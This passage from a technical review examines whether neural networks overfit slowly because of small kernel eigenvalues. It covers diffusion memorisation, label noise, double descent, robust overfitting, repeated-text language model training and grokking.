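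The theory also implies a limit on what such a model can generate. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues show that its samples follow a Gaussian distribution, so at best they match the data's pixel averages and pairwise correlations, which is not enough to draw a face. Escaping this limit takes feature learning, a more suitable architecture or data with a simpler underlying structure. The convolutional kernel of Urfin and colleagues did generate faces, so a suitable architecture seems to be enough for small greyscale portraits. This does not show that a fixed kernel describes larger image generators well.

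Favero and colleagues tested networks that do learn features. They trained U-Nets with 400 to 700 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar, whose rules build each string in several levels. They used the maximal update parameterisation, which prevents lazy training. The memorisation time was again proportional to n. In one grammar, learning all the rules takes about 4,096 examples. With 16,384 training examples, the network produced mostly valid new strings well before it began to copy. When trained on only 256, it didn't produce valid strings until it was copying them from the training set.

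In a deeper grammar that takes about 10,000 examples to learn, a network trained on 1,024 examples learned the lower-level rules but never the higher-level ones. Stopping training early prevented copying, but the new strings the network generated were correct only in their small-scale structure.

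## Do image classifiers and language models overfit slowly?

A perfect fit to the training data can be harmless for a classifier, whereas a diffusion model with a perfect fit can do little but copy that data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the test loss of ordinary deep networks tends to improve throughout training, so the last saved version is usually the best.

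If test error never rises during training, the model may be deteriorating so slowly that the rise would come only after training stops, or the slow directions might do no harm. Perfect training accuracy does not show which explanation is right, because accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each output falls. With labels of ±1, a random-feature model whose training errors are all around 0.01 classifies every training example correctly. Yet fitting those last small errors can still shift its predictions on new inputs by up to 100, as in the earlier worked example.

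### Loss and accuracy can move in opposite directions

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on 95 of 100 test images and 0.1 on the other five. Its accuracy is 95% and its average cross-entropy is 0.22. Later in training, the outputs that determine these probabilities have grown fivefold, and the model gets one more image right. Accuracy is now 96%, but average cross-entropy has doubled to 0.44, because each of the four remaining mistakes has a loss of 11.0 instead of 2.3.

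Under cross-entropy, the outputs keep growing whatever the kernel's eigenvalues, so a late rise in test loss with steady accuracy is poor evidence for the random-feature mechanism. A late rise in the share of wrong answers is better evidence, because scaling up the outputs cannot change which class scores highest. *Deep double descent*, the best-known study of this kind of rise in classifiers, tracks the share of wrong answers. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) leaves open how those curves relate to test-loss curves.

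### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

The best evidence that classifiers overfit slowly comes from training sets with wrong labels. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) trained a four-layer network on 50,000 MNIST digits after randomly changing some of the labels. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly and its test accuracy had dropped. When they stopped training early, the network gave nearly all the training images their true labels, even with half the labels corrupted.

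Their explanation uses the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. Similar images have similar gradients, so a step that changes the output on one changes the output on the others by almost as much. Imagine a cluster of 100 similar images, 80 with the correct label +1 and 20 with the wrong label −1. Suppose the kernel equals 1 for each image with itself and 0.999 for every pair of different images. The pattern that is constant across the cluster then has eigenvalue 99.9, and every pattern that sums to zero has eigenvalue 0.001.

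Gradient descent quickly moves all 100 outputs to the average label, 0.6. Every output is then on the correct side of zero, including those for the 20 images with wrong labels. To fit the wrong labels, gradient descent has to move those 20 outputs to −1 and the other 80 to 1, which takes about 100,000 times as long.

Li and colleagues prove the early part of this account for a network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights, a smooth activation function and squared loss. The inputs form K tight clusters of similar size, each with a single true label. If the labels are ±1 and at most a quarter of each cluster's labels are wrong, the network soon predicts the true label for every input near a cluster centre. This takes at most on the order of K steps when the clusters are clearly distinct.

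The required width is also modest, between order K² and order K⁴ for distinct clusters, and does not depend on n. The theorem of E and colleagues needs a width of at least n⁶. Li and colleagues can use a smaller width because their proof only needs the linear approximation to hold until the network has learned the few directions with large eigenvalues.

For the later part, they prove that the weights must move far to fit nearby inputs with different labels. If two inputs are a distance ε apart and their labels differ by δ, the hidden weights must move by at least order δ/ε to fit both. This bounds how far the weights move, but not how long that takes or how much the test error rises. In a simulation with two clusters, 400 examples and 1,000 hidden neurons, where about 15% of the labels were wrong, the losses on correctly and wrongly labelled examples were well separated after 80 steps. By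 step 4,500, the network had overfitted.

Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that deep networks can have the same kind of kernel. They computed the gradients of a CIFAR-10 network with about 270,000 parameters on 10,000 pictures of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 singular values of the gradient matrix were more than a tenth of the largest. Learning rates are proportional to the squares of these values, so the network would learn in all other directions at most a hundredth as fast as in the fastest one. The distribution of singular values looked similar before and after training.

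So networks overfit to wrong labels late in training. Small eigenvalues explain the delay in clustered data and are a likely cause in deep networks. However, the distribution of singular values alone does not show that the wrong labels lie along the slow directions or predict the epoch at which the network will fit them.

### Test error that rises and then falls again

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that test error can rise during training and then fall again, so slow deterioration is not the only process at work. They trained residual networks of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels replaced at random. In the smallest networks, which could not fit the training data, test error kept falling. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose. In large networks, it fell, rose as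 the training error approached zero, and then fell again. With 10% label noise, the final error could be lower than the first minimum.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes a similar dependence on size in convolutional networks trained with 20% noisy labels. Test error fell a second time only in networks wide enough to fit the training data.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that training time acts like model size. They define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number. When it is close to n, the number of training examples, the network can barely fit the data and has to distort its predictions to fit the wrong labels. When it is well above n, the network can fit them with less distortion. On this view, early stopping helps only in networks whose effective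 complexity is near n. The hypothesis is informal because they do not specify how far from n is far enough.

This proposal resembles the random-feature model at m = n, but the timing is different. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the peak at m = n appeared last and remained. In a large classifier, test error peaks and then falls as training continues. This recovery does not rule out a fixed kernel, because Bodin and Macris calculated a similar late bump for random features with noisy labels and large starting weights. But it does mean that a rise in a classifier's test error can't be assumed to be permanent.

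### Layers that learn at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, offer a competing explanation, in which the curve is a sum of several simpler ones. They start with linear regression on d independent inputs, where input i has variance sᵢ² and true weight wᵢ. With far more examples than inputs and noise of variance σ², the test error under gradient flow is approximately

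σ² + Σᵢ [sᵢ²wᵢ² exp(−2sᵢ²t) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−sᵢ²t))²].

Each term of the sum can fall and then rise, as the model first learns the input's true weight and then fits noise. In their example, one input has s = 1 and w = 1.5, and another has s = 0.15 and w = 10. Both contribute 2.25 to the variance of the target, but the model learns the second input's weight 44 times more slowly. With enough noise, the test error falls while the model learns the first weight, rises as it fits noise with that weight, and falls again when it learns the second.

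The slow direction causes the recovery here, not the damage. In this formula, fitting noise adds σ²/n to the test error in every direction, however slow. The slow input also varies little on new data, so an error in its weight has little effect. In a random-feature model near m = n, however, the slowest combinations of features are nearly zero on the training set but not on new inputs. A small eigenvalue is harmful only in the second case, and we can't tell from its size which case applies.

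Heckel and Yilmaz then studied a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. At initialisation, the large singular values of its gradient matrix belonged mostly to the weights of the last layer, so that layer should learn faster than the convolutional layers. When they reduced the step size of the last layer only, the second fall in test error disappeared, and the best test error during training improved. In a residual network, reducing the step size in the later half of the layers also removed the second fall.

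These are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than the shape of a curve. They show that the relative speeds of the layers affect how the test error changes over time. They do not isolate the effect of the small eigenvalues, because changing one layer's step size also changes the features that the other layers learn. The supporting theorem for two-layer networks relies on linearisation and requires a width of at least order n¹⁰, far beyond any network in the experiments.

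*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) removed the slow features from the input instead. The double descent disappeared, but the network's predictions on new data also got worse, so the slow features contained useful information. Changing the training dynamics removed the double descent without making the predictions worse. The study also found that label noise has to exceed a critical level before the effect appears.

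In these classifiers, the harm comes well after the first useful learning. The evidence links the curve to unequal learning speeds in general, but it doesn't show that the smallest eigenvalues cause the harm.

### Overfitting soon after a cut in step size

Adversarial training produces a much clearer case of overfitting, and it fits the random-feature account badly. It aims to make a classifier that still works when an attacker changes each pixel slightly. Each training step searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, then updates the network on the altered images. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under such an attack.

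Rice and colleagues trained networks this way on four image collections:

| Training images | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust error dropped immediately after the step size was cut at epoch 100, then rose for the rest of training, including after a second cut at epoch 150. With smoother step-size schedules, the error curve was smoother but still rose. Changing the network's size did not prevent this, and penalizing large weights worked no better than stopping early.

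For a fixed kernel and small steps, the amount of overfitting depends on training time t, the step size times the number of steps, so cutting the step size should postpone overfitting. If the first cut is tenfold, the next 50 epochs add only 5% to the training time of the first 100. A linear model would hardly change along its slow directions in that interval, but the robust classifier passes its best point and starts to get worse.

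The fixed-kernel equation also assumes fixed training inputs, but in adversarial training the attack changes the inputs as the network changes. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes the overfitting to an imbalance between the attack and the training procedure. It argues that once the step size is small, training becomes effective enough to memorise features that help on the training images but fail under attack on new ones. The same overfitting occurred with schedules that lower the step size gradually, because they also eventually make it small.

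Overfitting in adversarial training is therefore not slow, and these experiments give no evidence that small eigenvalues cause it. Large, noisy steps may instead have been preventing the network from fitting fine detail. In that case, the timing of overfitting would depend mainly on the step size rather than the kernel.

### When the learned features do the harm

In the slow-deterioration account, features are fixed and harmless, and the deterioration comes from the weights that combine them. In a network that learns features, the features themselves can also cause overfitting. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022) studied fully connected networks, which classify images better when they train lazily than when they learn features.

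They explain this by the kind of solution each regime produces. Feature learning concentrates a network on a few neurons, which helps if the target depends on a few directions of the input. If the target varies smoothly in all directions, a combination of a few neurons is too jagged, and a lazy network, which uses many neurons, predicts better. Petrini and colleagues calculated that lazy methods have lower test error for random smooth functions on a sphere.

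"Overfitting" here means higher test error at the end of training, not test error that rises during training. The result still shows that leaving the linear regime does not always help. A deep network could get worse late in training because its features have become too sparse, even if its kernel had no small eigenvalues.

### Language models on repeated text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% and the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. To see what happens when text runs out, they trained language models on the same 200 million tokens many times. They varied the weight decay and the number of passes, the latter in powers of two. Weight decay, usually set to 0.1, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

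| Parameters | Best number of passes at weight decay 0.1 | Best number of passes with tuned weight decay | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

With more passes than this at weight decay 0.1, training loss kept falling while the loss on held-out text rose. Larger models reached their lowest held-out loss sooner, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters ended up worse than the one with 600 million. Tuning the weight decay allowed about twice as many passes before held-out loss rose, and larger models again did better than smaller ones. Training on more text also allowed more passes.

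These numbers are close to the 9 to 14 passes that Yang and colleagues found. But each entry in the table comes from a separate run, whose step size falls to zero at the end, so the table does not show how one model's test error changes over time. Kim and colleagues also found that with strong weight decay, the loss falls slowly for most of a run and quickly near its end, so an unfinished run would give a misleading picture of overfitting.

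A large language model overfits quickly compared with the random-feature model. In the synthetic experiment with 500 features, test error stayed low until 100,000 times the training time needed to reach that level. A large language model at the usual weight decay goes past its best point when the number of passes over the training data increases from four to eight, so the choice of stopping time matters a good deal.

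Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition in hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. They first fitted a formula to models that saw each token once, and used it to predict the loss if the repeated tokens had been fresh. The actual loss was higher, and the simplest version of their law describes the difference as

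penalty = constant × number of repeats × (parameters ÷ distinct tokens).

Doubling a model's size therefore doubles the penalty for each repeat. The most flexible version of the law fitted best, and its penalty grew faster than linearly with the number of repeats. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the constant by about 70%, but it also raised the loss of models that saw the text only once.

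Growth that speeds up is compatible with the speed limit on random-feature models, whose test error can grow at most in proportion to t in the long run. While a slow direction is just starting to fit noise, its contribution to the test error grows as t², so even slow deterioration speeds up at first. The speed limit also does not apply directly to the penalty, which is a comparison with hypothetical fresh text under a different loss.

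The effect of size is a better test. The worst random-feature models are the slowest to deteriorate, but among language models at a fixed weight decay, overfitting harms the largest most and soonest, which suggests a different cause. This evidence is not decisive either, because larger networks may learn everything faster, as wider U-Nets did in the diffusion experiments. Separating these explanations would require measuring how quickly each model learns useful patterns as well as how quickly it overfits.

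Lovelace and colleagues also tested their law by using it to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The resulting model, with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, against 20.4 for a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes. Lower perplexity did not always come with better performance on other tasks. In one comparison, the model with standard weight decay had a slightly better perplexity, 18.5 against 18.8, but did worse on average across 19 language-understanding tasks.

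### Why weight decay and masking help

In a linear model, weight decay acts much like a ridge penalty. A penalty of strength λ multiplies the final weight along a direction with eigenvalue r by r/(r + λ). For λ = 0.01, the model keeps 99% of the weight at r = 1 but only 1% at r = 0.0001. If small eigenvalues caused the overfitting, we would therefore expect strong weight decay to help, as it does.

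We would also expect this in many other cases. In Montanari and Urbani's two-layer network, for example, overfitting begins only after the output weights have grown, so a penalty on those weights should delay it too. The effect of weight decay shows that fitting the remaining errors takes large weights, but it doesn't show that a fixed kernel determines how large they must be.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Its loss on held-out text fell substantially, from 3.88 at a weight decay of 0.1 to 3.42 when they tuned the weight decay, number of passes and step size together.

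They made the same comparison for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and stronger weight decay lowered the loss from 3.60 to 3.48. With weak weight decay, hiding tokens had prevented much of the overfitting seen in the ordinary model. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that held-out loss still eventually rises for every model size and amount of text, though it rises later when there is more distinct text.

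Xu and colleagues then added masking to an ordinary language model, training it to predict the next token from both the intact text and a copy with some tokens hidden. Masking lowered the loss further at every model size, by about 0.006 in the smallest and 0.03 in the largest. They suggest that a model can memorise a passage by recognising details specific to it, such as a rare name, and that hiding these details forces the model to use patterns that also occur elsewhere. This explanation is about what the model memorises, so it would hold whether the kernel was fixed or changing.

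### The random-feature theory of scaling laws

A random-feature model can reproduce some of these regularities. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solved such a model with eigenvalues that decline as a power law. They found that its loss falls as a power of training time, model size and amount of data.

The dependence on time follows from the learning rates. If the k-th direction has a learning rate of k^(−b), the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/b) directions by time t. With b = 2, training for 100 times as long lets it learn ten times as many directions. Each new direction contributes less than the one before, so the loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

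When the model trains repeatedly on the same examples, a gap between training and test loss grows gradually. The training set gives a good estimate of the leading directions, so at first repeated examples are almost as useful as new ones. It gives a poorer estimate of the later directions, where the model increasingly fits chance patterns in the sample. This agrees with the finding that training on the same text a few times does little harm.

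Xu and colleagues found that more distinct text helped larger models more, whereas the standard scaling-law formula implies the same benefit at every size. The theory can also account for their finding. In a random-feature model, the loss depends mainly on whichever of training time, model size or data is scarcest, so extra text does little for a model that is too small to use it.

However, the gap between training and test loss can grow without test loss rising. Test loss rises only when the harm from the late directions outweighs what the model still learns from them, as can happen in the random-feature model that Yang and colleagues analyse. Kim, Lovelace, Xu and their colleagues report losses from experiments on repeated text, but no kernel eigenvalues. Overfitting in language models is therefore well documented and only moderately delayed, but its connection to small eigenvalues remains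 a hypothesis.

### Memorising and generalising in algorithmic tasks

With ordinary text, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in training loss comes from learning rules and how much from memorising. The two are easier to distinguish on small algorithmic tasks, where researchers also first described grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two processes separately. They trained small transformers on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime number and recorded how many epochs the models took to solve new problems. They then trained the same models on random answers with the same information content, which the models could only memorise.

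The time needed to memorise the data depended mainly on the fraction f of the model's capacity that the data would fill. The estimated capacity was 0.785 bits per parameter. Memorisation takes about 12 exp(11.1 f) epochs, which is 37 epochs for f = 0.1 and about 3,100 for f = 0.5. Making a model five times larger, so that f falls from 0.5 to 0.1, therefore cuts the number of epochs by a factor of about 85.

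Smaller models, even those with enough capacity to memorise everything, generalised faster than they memorised, and their test accuracy rose together with training accuracy. As models grew, the time to memorise fell more steeply than the time to generalise. Grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. The fitted curves implied that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, and none of the tested sizes did for 197 and 199.

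So memorisation is not inherently slow. A large enough model memorises first, whereas slow deterioration requires memorisation to come later. This dependence on size resembles the language-model results, where larger models overfit after fewer passes.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) tracked generalisation and memorisation within one model. The transformers learned to produce the table of scores that a standard algorithm uses to align two DNA sequences. Each table was followed by four random bits, fixed for each training example, which the model could only memorise. With little data, the models fitted the tables and the random bits at about the same time. With more data, they fitted the tables first, although the tables were much longer.

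The model took more training steps to memorise the random bits as the data set grew, partly because, with batches of fixed size, it sees each example less often in a larger data set. More data also delays memorisation in diffusion models, but it does not delay learning what the examples share. Here, very large data sets also slowed the learning of the rule. In experiments with simpler rules, the researchers traced some of this slowdown to the loss of chance imbalances, which give the model an easy first approximation to the rule in small data sets but fade as data are added.

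### Collapse after grokking

Grokking is a late improvement in test performance, the opposite of overfitting. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) describes experiments in which test error kept falling after the network fit the training data perfectly, while the effective number of parameters it used on test inputs diverged from the number it used on training inputs. Neither change would have been visible from training error alone.

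The improvement may not last. Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*. Test accuracy rose late, as in other cases of grokking, then collapsed much later while training accuracy stayed perfect. Larger outputs cannot explain this fall in accuracy, and the delay is long enough to count as slow overfitting.

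The measurements, if anything, suggest that small eigenvalues don't explain the collapse. Prakash and Martin examined the weight matrices of individual layers, not the tangent kernel, and found that unusually large singular values appeared around the time of the collapse, even after shuffling the entries of each matrix. A few oversized weights could produce such values. The collapse looks more like the feature unlearning in two-layer networks, where growing weights destroy what the network had learned, than like the slow fitting of directions present from the start. Recomputing the tangent kernel before and after the collapse would show whether the network had always been slow to fit the harmful directions.
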